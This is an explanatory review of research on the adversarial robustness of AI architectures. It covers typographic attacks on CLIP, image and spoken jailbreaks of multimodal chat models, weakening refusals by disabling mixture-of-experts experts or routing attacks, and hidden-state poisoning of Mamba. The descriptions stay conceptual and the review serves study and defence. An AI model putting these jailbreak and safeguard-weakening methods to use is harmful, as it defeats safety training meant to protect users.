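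In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how common the weakness had become. They photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, and made a copy of each picture with the word covered. They then had 99 image-text models choose between the object and the written word for each picture. The visible words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.2 to 33.9 percent, so it chose the written word about two-thirds of the time.

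Training data made a large difference here as well. One team trained the same vision transformer on ten datasets, and its scores on the pictures with notes ranged from 68 to 92 percent. Architecture mattered less. Among OpenAI's own models, vision transformers averaged 43.6 percent and convolutional networks 35.8. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes the weakness as "structurally encoded" in the model's attention circuit. But training produces that circuit, and the spread between datasets suggests that different training can weaken the effect considerably.

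### Image inputs in chat models

Developers can let a language model answer questions about pictures by connecting an image encoder to it. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two early open models of this kind, used CLIP's encoder without changing it. The language model receives the image embeddings alongside the user's words. If its safety training covered only text, it has learned to refuse harmful written requests but has not been trained to handle hostile images.

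Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that small changes to an image could easily get models that accept both images and text to produce harmful text. The best automated attacks on text at the time were much less reliable. Gradient attacks suit images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas an attacker can change text only by replacing whole words or parts of words. Carlini and colleagues warned against concluding that text-only models were safer, because brute-force search found harmful inputs that the text attacks had missed. They conjectured that better text attacks might achieve the same level of control, and stronger ones appeared within months.

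*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result for images. According to *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, both papers showed weaker defences against attackers with full access to the model. The survey gave two reasons: images offer a vast number of possible inputs, and a model that can write anything gives an attacker more possible goals than a classifier does.

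*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) showed that attackers do not need full access to a model. Using only the image encoder, the researchers made harmless-looking pictures that broke the safety training of several chat models. A company that keeps its language model secret may therefore still be vulnerable if it uses a public encoder. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) later described single images that overrode safeguards across many requests, with success rates of up to 93 percent on certain models. Some of these images also worked on models whose architectures the researchers had not used to make them.

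One response is to make the encoder itself more robust. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) does this with a form of adversarial training that needs no labels. For each training picture *x*, the method looks for the small change *d* that moves the embedding furthest from where the original encoder φ₀ put it. It then adjusts the new encoder φ to reduce that distance:

minimise over φ: max ‖φ(x + d) − φ₀(x)‖², with no pixel changed by more than ε

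Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, developers can put the new encoder into an existing chat model. With an encoder trained at ε = 4/255, LLaVA withstood the attack in the paper's demonstration and still gave good answers. The architecture did not change, so at least part of the original weakness came from training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that leaving out language gives up useful guidance, and reports that training with high-quality text descriptions improves robustness. Captions may therefore help against small pixel changes, even though they did not explain CLIP's performance on changed data.

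A written word changes pixels by far more than 4/255, so this kind of training was not designed to stop it. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the language model can make up for some of the encoder's weakness. LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters lost about 40 points when a note appeared in the picture, while one with 34 billion lost 14, although all three used the same OpenAI encoder. GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on the sticky-note test brought no clear improvement and lowered overall performance.

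### From text to speech

Early voice assistants transcribed speech and passed the text to a language model. Newer "omni-models" process sound directly, and training gives a spoken sentence and its written form similar internal representations. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this similarity would make jailbreaks written as text work when spoken. "Alignment" in the title means the match between speech and text, not safety training.

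Their argument starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence between a model's representations of spoken and written jailbreaks is at most δ, then

|P(unsafe answer to speech) − P(unsafe answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

When δ is 0, speech and text are equally dangerous. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. In the older systems that transcribe speech, if the transcription is accurate, δ is 0 by definition, so the theorem gives no reason to think those systems were safer.

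Chen and colleagues tested five omni-models on 100 kinds of harmful request, scoring the answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. Plain requests averaged 0.04 in writing and 0.05 in speech, so the models' basic safety training worked for both. Three kinds of text jailbreak averaged 0.71, 0.87 and 0.82, and their spoken versions averaged 0.45, 0.61 and 0.70. Four attacks designed for audio averaged between 0.23 and 0.62. Each written jailbreak had a higher average score than any spoken or audio attack.

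The measured divergences fit the theory fairly well. For one jailbreak on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence was 0.02, which allows a difference of up to 0.10 between the speech and text scores. The actual scores were 0.75 and 0.84. Another jailbreak, which relied on detailed written formatting, lost much of its effect when spoken. Its divergence was 3.33, too large for the theorem to limit the difference.

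InteractiveOmni, another of the five, shows how a poor match between speech and text can look like safety. Of the text jailbreaks converted to speech, the most effective scored only 0.35, against 0.83 for the written version. But two of the attacks designed for audio scored 0.63 and 0.69, so the model's apparent resistance to spoken versions of text attacks did not extend to all attacks designed for audio.

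Chen and colleagues do not claim that a close match is the only reason jailbreaks carry over. They also found small divergences for plain harmful requests, which the models refused in both text and speech. Refusals may therefore carry over too, in which case better safety training on text would also protect speech inputs.

### Are image generators that understand more less safe?

In March 2026, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues) compared image generators and appeared to show that an older design, diffusion, was safer than a newer one, the multimodal language model. Diffusion image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, while multimodal language models combine language understanding and image generation in one system. The study tested two versions of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 and five multimodal language models. Each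 model made ten pictures for each of 1,184 unsafe requests, and an automated classifier judged whether the pictures were unsafe.

On a set of long, detailed requests, the two diffusion models produced unsafe pictures 28 and 20 percent of the time, and the multimodal models did so 30 to 61 percent of the time. The researchers had switched off all external filters, so differences in filtering after generation do not explain the gap. But the models came from different developers and were trained on different data, and the researchers mention the datasets as one possible cause.

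They also found that failures to interpret the requests helped explain the diffusion models' low scores. On 50 requests with complex wording, 80 percent of one diffusion model's pictures and 66 percent of the other's were damaged, showing garbled shapes or bits of text instead of a scene. For the multimodal models, the rate was never above 4.5 percent. The classifier marked almost all the damaged pictures as safe. Replacing the unsafe words with harmless ones hardly changed the damage rates, so the diffusion models were not refusing the unsafe requests. Both also scored zero on requests in Chinese because they could not interpret them.

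With an external filter on, 2.7 percent of the larger Stable Diffusion model's pictures were unsafe on requests from the message board 4chan. If 80 percent of its pictures were damaged on these requests too, then by a rough calculation about 13.5 percent of the intact ones were unsafe, which falls within the multimodal models' range of 10 to 37 percent. The faster version would still be below that range, at about 4 percent. The damage rates come from a small sample chosen for its difficult language, so the true correction is probably smaller.

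The ranking also depended on which classifier was used and which models were compared. A second classifier, which agreed with human reviewers less often than the first (73.5 versus 89.2 percent), gave the multimodal model Janus a lower score on the long requests than the larger Stable Diffusion model (31 versus 38 percent). On a set of shorter requests, another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, scored 49 percent, higher than two of the five multimodal models.

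## Are mixture-of-experts models harder to attack than dense ones?

In 2022, researchers at Google reported that image classifiers built from "experts" resisted adversarial examples better than dense ones, and they gave a mathematical reason this could happen. Most recent open language models use the same design. For those models, researchers have mainly studied a different property, whether a model refuses harmful requests, and have found several new weaknesses and ways to reduce them.

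### Experts and the router

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens (pieces of text or patches of a picture), and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A dense model runs the whole feed-forward network on every token. In some or all layers, a mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them.

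The router is usually a very small network. For each token *x*, it gives every expert a score, turns the scores into weights, and keeps only the *k* experts with the highest ones. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x), summed over the *k* chosen experts

where *fᵢ* is the output of expert *i* and *pᵢ* is its weight. The other experts don't run at all. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total, and runs 8 per layer for each token. It uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time.

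Developers choose this design because adding experts makes a model larger with almost no extra computation per token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 all use it, according to *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026). Many recent versions also have a few shared experts, which run on every token regardless of routing.

### Why experts could make a model less sensitive

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, measured sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant. For a function *f*, this is the smallest number *L* for which

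|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the difference between them. If *L* is 2, changing the input by 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.02. Other things being equal, a smaller constant leaves less room for an attacker who can make only small changes.

A 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke gave a reason to think experts might help. Under the theorem, any function with *P* parameters that memorises *N* training examples, each made of *D* numbers, has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly √(ND/P). Larger models can therefore be less sensitive to changes in their input, though they aren't guaranteed to be. The bound doesn't depend on how much computation a model uses, so Puigcerver and colleagues asked whether a model could get the benefit of more parameters when most of them are inactive for any given input.

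They analysed a simplified model in which all the experts run and the router only sets their weights. Each expert has a routing vector *sᵢ*, and its weight grows with the match between *sᵢ* and the input. They proved that

L ≤ (largest Lᵢ) + (largest value over x of ‖Σ pᵢ fᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)‖)

where *Lᵢ* is the Lipschitz constant of expert *i* and *s̄* is the weighted average of the routing vectors. The first part is the sensitivity of the experts themselves. The second comes from the router, because a small change to the input can shift weight from one expert to another.

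With two experts, the router's part becomes much simpler. If the first expert has weight *p*, the second has 1 − *p*, and the average is s̄ = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂. Subtracting this from each routing vector gives

s₁ − s̄ = (1 − p)(s₁ − s₂) and s₂ − s̄ = −p(s₁ − s₂)

and putting both into the sum gives

p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂)

This term is zero when the router gives all the weight to one expert, so that *p* is 0 or 1. For given experts, it is largest on the boundary where the router weights both equally. There *p* is ½ and the term is ¼(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂).

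Suppose the routing vectors differ by 4 and each expert has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the experts output 2.0 and 1.9 on the boundary, the router's term is ¼ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.1, and the total bound is 1.1. If they output 2 and −8, the term is ¼ × 10 × 4 = 10 and the bound is 11, so the same small change to the input could have ten times the effect. Away from the boundary, at *p* = 0.99, the term for those dissimilar experts drops to about 0.4.

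A mixture of experts can still come out ahead if dividing the data makes each expert's job easier. Puigcerver and colleagues proved this for linear experts, which compute f(x) = w · x and have a Lipschitz constant equal to the length of *w*. They also assumed that the routing is fixed in advance, so the router's term disappears, and that each expert's data lie in a subspace orthogonal to all the others, meaning at right angles to them. A single dense model has to handle all these directions at once, so its *w* is the sum of the experts' vectors. Because those vectors are at right angles,

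‖w‖² = ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖w_E‖²

If all *E* vectors have the same length, each expert is less sensitive than the dense model, with a constant 1/√E as large. With four experts, each expert's constant would be half the dense model's, and with 32 it would be less than a fifth.

The advantage shrinks as the experts' data overlap, and it can reverse. In one of the paper's examples, two experts receive mirror-image inputs with the same correct answers. The best dense linear model then has *w* = 0, which makes it less sensitive than either expert, but only because it gives the same useless answer to every input.

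Real mixture-of-experts models do not meet these assumptions. Their experts are not linear, their routers learn during training, and nothing forces the data into orthogonal subspaces. Most also use only the top few experts, so the output can jump when one expert replaces another, and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. The theory therefore shows that an advantage is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models have one.

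### The tests on pictures

Puigcerver and colleagues compared a dense vision transformer with a version that replaced every second feed-forward network with 32 experts, two of which processed each image patch. Both models trained on the same 300 million images and then on ImageNet, with nearly the same recipe. The two models were much more closely matched than those in many of the early comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks.

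The mixture-of-experts model had an error rate of 17.8 percent on unaltered ImageNet pictures, compared with 19.3 percent for the dense model. It also had the lower error rate under a 40-step gradient attack, across a wide range of limits on the pixel changes. The ranking was the same under a stronger 100-step attack and after both models had gone through adversarial training. An attack aimed at how the router spreads work among the experts gave the attacker no significant advantage.

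According to the paper's summary, the two models use the same amount of computation, but the expert model needed 12.4 billion operations per picture and the dense model 8.9 billion. A larger dense model, which needed 17.9 billion, roughly matched the expert model's results. The evidence therefore shows that experts provide a given level of robustness with less computation, but not that a dense model can't reach the same level.

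The number of experts also mattered less than the ideal theory suggests. On the original training dataset, robustness improved up to 16 experts and then levelled off. On ImageNet, all the models with more than two experts did about equally well.

The attacks often changed which experts ran. On a scale from 0 (the same experts) to 1 (entirely different ones), the change in one layer reached about 0.2 under the 40-step attack and 0.5 under the stronger one. Because the model still kept its lead, Puigcerver and colleagues inferred that experts on either side of a boundary give similar outputs, which would keep f₁ − f₂ small. This explanation is plausible, but it means the robustness depends on experts being partly redundant. Puigcerver and colleagues note that too much redundancy wastes the extra capacity that experts are supposed to provide.

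Attacks that don't use gradients would have been a useful further check. Each expert is either selected or not, so an attacker learns little from gradients about what happens when one expert replaces another. Gradient-free attacks also exposed a false claim about neural ODEs.

### Do refusals depend on a few experts?

In *SAFEX* (2025), researchers at Shenzhen University and ByteDance identified and disabled experts associated with refusals in four language models. Disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 93.6 to 71.6 percent. The paper calls this a 22 percent drop, but it is a drop of 22 percentage points, or 23.5 percent in relative terms. In the other three models, disabling between two and five experts lowered the refusal rate by 19.6 to 22.4 points.

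Describing the 12 experts as 0.2 percent of the total exaggerates how concentrated refusal is. Some experts run far more often than others, so these 12 may account for much more than 0.2 percent of the computation on a harmful request. The model also still refused more than 70 percent of the requests without them. The main results don't include a comparison with 12 randomly chosen experts that run equally often, which would have shown how much of the drop in refusals came from general damage to the model.

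The paper also has no equally targeted test on a dense model. Its results table lists three dense models but leaves this test blank for them, since they have no experts to disable. Researchers could instead disable a similarly small set of neurons linked to refusals. Work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 suggests that dense models would be fragile too. They found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal state, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. The experiment in *SAFEX* shows that switching off a few experts can weaken refusals, but not that refusals are more fragile in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones.

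*SAFEX* compares the two designs on jailbreaks, which cut the refusal rate of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 points, to 45.2 percent, and that of the dense Qwen3-32B by 27.8 points, to 64.8 percent. The paper attributes the difference to the architecture. But the dense model uses almost ten times as many parameters on each token, though the two are about the same total size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of computation per token.

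A smaller study, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), found less concentration. It compared ten harmless and ten harmful requests, and most experts served both kinds. Switching off five experts reduced refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful requests in one experiment, and switching off a different five reduced them from 34 to 22 in another. The unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two experiments, so these results are too noisy to give a good estimate of the effect's size.

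Only someone with a copy of the model can switch off its experts, and that person could also retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Attacks that use only the input also work. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 39.7 percent on six hosted models for its routing attack combined with an existing jailbreak, compared with 20.8 percent for earlier jailbreaks.

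Safety training can go wrong in a way specific to mixture-of-experts models. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary safety training can teach the router to avoid unsafe experts without making those experts any safer. When they restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. They then held the routing fixed and retrained only the experts that successful jailbreaks used most. Next, they trained the router to treat jailbreaks like plain harmful requests. On three models, this stopped nearly all single-turn jailbreaks, and the success rate of an adaptive attack also stayed low.

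Meng and colleagues instead gave extra safety training to the shared experts, because no change in routing can bypass them. They adjusted a number of parameters equal to at most 0.25 percent of the model's total. This cut attack success rates by up to 60 percent and lowered the average score on five capability tests by at most 1.4 percent. Both methods keep the basic design, which suggests that at least some of the weakness comes from how developers train these models.

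### Running fewer experts for speed

A company running a mixture-of-experts model can also weaken the model's refusals by accident. The software often lets the company use fewer experts per token than the developer intended, to make the model faster. Companies usually check whether this lowers accuracy, but not whether it weakens refusals.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., November 2026) tested this shortcut on nine models. Keeping about two-thirds of the usual experts made text generation 15 to 28 percent faster when a processor handled eight requests at once. The researchers then gave the models 472 harmful requests, using a published jailbreak. The attack success rate rose from 46.6 to 65.0 percent for Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points for OLMoE, and by 6.6 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points on these models.

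The effect was far from universal. Attack success rates fell by 5.3 points for Moonlight and 4.2 for Qwen3, and the rest showed no significant increase at this setting. On plain harmful requests, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate did not change. Results also depended on the judge. Human reviewers measured a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and only 2.5 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the second rise was not statistically significant.

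Much of the difference between models may come from whether they rescale the weights of the chosen experts to add up to a fixed total. Without rescaling, dropping an expert reduces the experts' combined contribution to the output. All five models without rescaling became significantly less safe at some reduced number of experts. Of the four with rescaling, only Qwen3 did, and only when reduced to 2 of its 8 experts, by which point its accuracy had already collapsed.

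Using fewer experts weakened safety mostly while the model read the request and began its reply. Of the 101 responses from Qwen1.5-MoE that became harmful, 92 differed from the original response at the first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore used all the experts for the request and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that. On the three affected models, this limited the change in attack success to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85 percent of the speedup with small batches of requests. On 889 new requests, it reduced the rise in attack success from between 5.8 and 21.4 points to between 0.6 and 2.6.

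The fix protects only the start of a reply, so a jailbreak can get around it by delaying the decision to comply until after the eighth token. In one such test on Ling-lite, attack success rose by 12.5 points with the fix and by 6.8 without it. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks.

This study shows that a safety test of a mixture-of-experts model applies only to the number of experts running during the test. It does not show that experts make a model less safe overall, because dense models can also refuse fewer harmful requests after an operator compresses them to save computation.

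### Are experts easier to interpret?

Splitting a network into parts could also make it easier to inspect. In a dense model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to tell what the neuron does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared the neurons of dense and mixture-of-experts models, using 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code.

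For each concept, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activity of just a few neurons. One neuron was often enough in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually required more. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also did better than a dense model from the same family with 7 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

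The comparison favoured the experts in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it, so part of the sorting was done before the classifier started. They also picked the best result across all experts and layers, which gave the mixture-of-experts models many more chances to score well. The first advantage is arguably part of the design's real benefit, since the router does the same sorting in normal use.

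Herbst and colleagues then had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert in selected layers of three models. A second language model used the descriptions to guess which pieces of text had activated each expert, and it usually did well. Most experts performed narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rather than covering a whole subject like biology.

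Easier inspection would help people audit a model, but it doesn't make the model harder to attack. Herbst and colleagues warn that someone could use what inspection reveals to find and disable the parts responsible for safety, and *SAFEX* did this.

### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for confining a model's dangerous knowledge to experts that can be removed. The method adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from existing ones that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching group. The developer can then delete the new experts before releasing the model, or keep them in a version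 for authorised users.

Deleting the experts leaves a lot of the knowledge behind, so the researchers follow it with an "unlearning" step, which disrupts the remaining network's internal response to hazardous text. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on topics such as biological weapons and hacking, where guessing scores 25 percent. The results for biology on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B were:

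| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts in place, rest of the model cleaned | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| New experts deleted, no unlearning | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Unlearning only, no new experts | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% | 77.2% |

Jin and colleagues report that deleting the experts lowers the MMLU score by less than 3 points. That figure compares the last row of the table with the second, but the drop from the original model is 5.2 points, much of it in biology and health. Losses varied in the other tests. In the test of hacking knowledge on Google's Gemma 4, the WMDP score fell from 50.8 to 29.4 percent and MMLU fell by only 2.4 points, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 percent. Further training recovered most of that loss.

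Unlearning alone achieves most of the reduction in score, so the stronger argument for removable experts is that the suppressed knowledge returns more slowly. Developers and users often train a model further on ordinary data, which can bring that knowledge back. After 250 million tokens of such training, a model with unlearning alone rose to 78.8 percent on WMDP biology. The model with removable experts rose to only 42.8 percent if the developer kept the new experts in place during the extra training and deleted them afterward.

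Someone who downloads the released model can't do that, because the new experts are already gone. When the researchers trained this version directly, its score rose to 63.0 percent. That result is more relevant for a model that anyone can download and modify, and it is still better than unlearning alone. But the extra training left out life-science material, so the result doesn't show what someone trying to restore the knowledge could achieve.

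A mixture-of-experts model has parts that a developer can add and delete, but it gets this benefit only if the developer moves the knowledge into those parts.

### Direct comparisons with dense models

In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared three families of mixture-of-experts language models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. For the tests on harmful requests, they gave both kinds the same instruction training, with safety examples removed. The two designs produced about equally harmful answers, and the mixture-of-experts design had its clearest advantage in the smallest pair of models.

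The mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense ones by an average of 2.41 percent on sentences that people had written or selected to be hard for language models, and by 1.92 percent on changed data. These "adversarial" tests were fixed sets of difficult questions, so no attacker was adapting to the model being tested. The result also depended on training settings. The models were small, with at most 3.5 billion active parameters, and not all pairs shared the same original training data.

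Later comparisons don't settle the question. The jailbreak results in *SAFEX* favour dense models, while mixture-of-experts models took the top places in Li and colleagues' safety ranking. Neither study compared matched models.

The findings about refusals don't contradict the 2022 claim, because they concern a different property. Puigcerver and colleagues studied how much a classifier's output changes when an attacker slightly alters a picture. Switching off experts changes the model itself, whereas a Lipschitz constant only limits the effect of changes to the input. A jailbreak can change the input by any amount, so even a model with a small Lipschitz constant could go from refusing to complying.

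## Are state-space models more robust than transformers?

State-space models replace attention, the step that lets a transformer look back at earlier text, with a memory of fixed size. In March 2024, researchers reported that an image model of this kind resisted adversarial examples better than vision transformers. Its lead shrank as the models grew, and part of the lead was due to testing with a weak attack. In state-space language models, a short piece of text can damage the contents of the memory, although models that combine state-space and transformer designs have mostly withstood this.

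### A memory of fixed size

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model keeps only a hidden state, *h*, a list of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. For each token *x*, it updates the state and reads its output *y* from it:

hₜ = Aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ · xₜ

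yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

*A* sets how much of the old state is kept, *B* sets how strongly the new token affects the state, and *C* sets what the model reads out from it. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input, which is why developers are interested in the design.

Early versions such as S4 used the same *A*, *B* and *C* for every token. Mamba, introduced in 2023, computes *B*, *C* and a step size Δ from the token itself. The step size then controls retention:

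Aₜ = exp(Δₜ · A)

Δ is always positive and the entries of *A* are negative, so retention lies between 0 and 1, and a larger step Δ means more forgetting. This lets the model ignore filler and make room for important information.

Suppose the memory is a single number and *A* is −1. A token with a step size of 0.105 gives a retention of 0.9, so after ten such tokens, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the old state remains. A single token with a step size of 4.6 gives a retention of 0.01, which leaves 1 percent. In a transformer, a later token can draw attention away from an earlier one, but it can't erase the earlier token's record.

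### VMamba and small changes to pictures

VMamba splits an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but reads them in sequence along several paths across the image. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) compared it with three families of vision transformer. The closest match was Swin, which has a similar layered structure and similar accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison used one-step and five-step gradient attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255.

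They concluded that VMamba "has better adversarial robustness than Transformer architectures", but found that its lead over Swin under the five-step attack fell from 21.0 points for the smallest models to 12.2 for the largest. VMamba also did better when the attack could alter only a few patches. With four patches under attack, the largest VMamba kept 10.2 percent accuracy and the largest Swin kept 2.2 percent.

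Three months later, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*. Each cell below gives VMamba's robust accuracy, then Swin's. Malik's team used an easier set of pictures, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Model size | Five-step attack, 1/255 (March 2024) | Repeated attack, 1/255 (June 2024) | One-step attack, 8/255 (June 2024) |
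|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.3 / 7.3 | 24.0 / 12.6 | 42.9 / 28.9 |
| Small | 34.5 / 18.3 | 32.5 / 25.9 | 48.4 / 48.0 |
| Base | 33.8 / 21.6 | 33.1 / 30.1 | 51.2 / 54.8 |

At base size, VMamba led Swin by 3 points in one of the June tests and trailed it in the other. Under a repeated attack with changes of up to 4/255, every model in the June study, including the convolutional networks, scored below 1 percent. Any advantage is therefore limited to changes smaller than researchers usually allow.

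Du and colleagues' analysis gives another reason for doubt. They repeated the five-step attack while switching off the gradient through one parameter at a time. When the attack ignored Δ, the base-size VMamba's accuracy fell from 33.8 to 23.2 percent. They took this as evidence that Δ defends the model, but the attack probably got stronger because the gradient through Δ was misleading, much like the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Against the stronger attack, VMamba's lead over Swin at base size shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.6. This comparison is a little unfair to VMamba, because nobody tuned the attack on Swin in the same way. A misleading gradient also doesn't explain VMamba's large lead at the smallest size, where ignoring Δ made the attack weaker.

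Switching off the gradient through *A* changed nothing. Du and colleagues attributed this to the attack's difficulty in estimating that gradient. A simpler explanation is that VMamba uses the same *A* for every image, so an attacker computing the gradient for the pixels never needs the gradient for *A*.

VMamba's lead over Swin held up better on altered images. Malik and colleagues measured average accuracies of 41.5 percent for the base VMamba and 39.0 percent for Swin across four altered versions of ImageNet. But a modern convolutional network scored 41.7 percent, and a plain vision transformer scored 45.5 percent, probably because it had trained on more images. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) also found that a vision transformer outperformed a Mamba model on altered versions of ImageNet.

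### Adversarial training and the effect of attention

None of those models had been trained to resist attacks. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, adversarially trained five designs: S4, DSS and S5, which treat every token alike; Mamba; and Mega, which adds attention to a state-space layer. The networks were small and processed each CIFAR-10 picture as a sequence of 1,024 pixels.

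The paper starts with a theorem about how far an attack moves the output. If the attacker's changes average μ per step, the expected squared error is at least

μ² · c · Σⱼ (|λ₁| · |λ₂| · … · |λⱼ₋₁|) · (Cⱼ Bⱼ)²

where *c* is a constant and each λ is the smallest eigenvalue of *A* at one step, roughly the lowest rate at which any part of the memory persists. The sum has one term per token because each error stays in memory while later ones arrive. In S4, DSS and S5 the parameters don't depend on the input, so the model can't adjust them when a picture looks suspicious. Qi and colleagues argue that this floor limits what adversarial training can achieve.

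The theorem makes it plausible that training would be difficult, but it doesn't prove that training must fail. Training can still change the parameters, and the floor drops to zero if the attacker's changes average out to zero.

For Mamba, the paper warns of a different problem, an "explosion" of errors when Δ approaches zero, because the formula for the input term divides by Δ. For a single number, that formula is

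B̄ = [(exp(ΔA) − 1) / (ΔA)] · ΔB

As Δ shrinks, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the whole term approaches zero and the explosion doesn't follow. But the experiments did find something like it. After one kind of adversarial training, the gap between Mamba's internal features for clean and attacked pictures grew more than 40-fold across its state-space layers, for reasons that are still unclear.

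The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard adversarial training and after TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between a model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. "Combined" is a strong set of four attacks.

| Design | Standard: no attack | Standard: combined | TRADES: no attack | TRADES: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7% | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.6% |
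| DSS | 64.9% | 31.7% | 65.1% | 32.6% |
| S5 | 53.9% | 28.9% | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| Mamba | 58.7% | 33.1% | 60.9% | 29.9% |
| Mega (with attention) | 72.5% | 25.8% | 71.0% | 37.5% |

Attention clearly helped on unaltered pictures. Qi and colleagues also credit it with the best results under attack, but for the combined attacks this holds only with TRADES. With standard training, Mega did best against the type of attack it had trained on and worst against the combined set. It also overfitted, with its accuracy against the training attack peaking at 40.5 percent in the 39th pass through the data and ending at 30.7 percent.

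Testing a model against the same attack used in its training can be very misleading. After standard adversarial training on handwritten digits, S4 correctly classified 99.9 percent of digits altered by that attack, but only 53.3 percent of unaltered digits and 0.3 percent of digits altered by a combination of attacks.

Qi and colleagues suspected that attention helped by rescaling the state-space layer's output, so they replaced it with a much simpler learned scaling step. With TRADES, the best version raised DSS from 32.6 to 37.6 percent under the combined attacks, level with Mega. The benefit came from a small part that other designs can borrow, as it did with the activation function in vision transformers. But it wasn't reliable, since the same version lowered DSS to 28.5 percent with standard training.

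That table includes no ordinary transformer, so it can't show which family gains more from adversarial training. Malik and colleagues compared the two and found that VMamba did better on a ten-category set of larger photographs, while a vision transformer did better on CIFAR-10.

### Overwriting a language model's memory

An attacker may control a whole passage of a language model's input, such as part of a web page or a job application. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) asked whether a short inserted phrase could make Mamba lose information from earlier in its input.

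Suppose every token in the phrase has a retention of at most ρ. After *L* tokens, no more than ρᴸ of the old state is left. If the last token adds new content of size *m*, that content outweighs the old state once

L > log(‖h‖ / m) / (−log ρ)

where ‖h‖ is the size of the old state. If the old state is ten times as large as the new content, four tokens are enough at ρ = 0.5, but it takes about 230 at ρ = 0.99. Overwriting is therefore always possible in principle, and the practical question is whether a trained model has tokens that make it forget quickly.

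A simple search found six-token strings that left the state of Mamba's first layer almost the same whether or not any text came before them. But most strings from a stronger search of this kind did less damage to Mamba's answers than ordinary phrases did, so wiping the first layer's memory is not enough to make the whole model forget.

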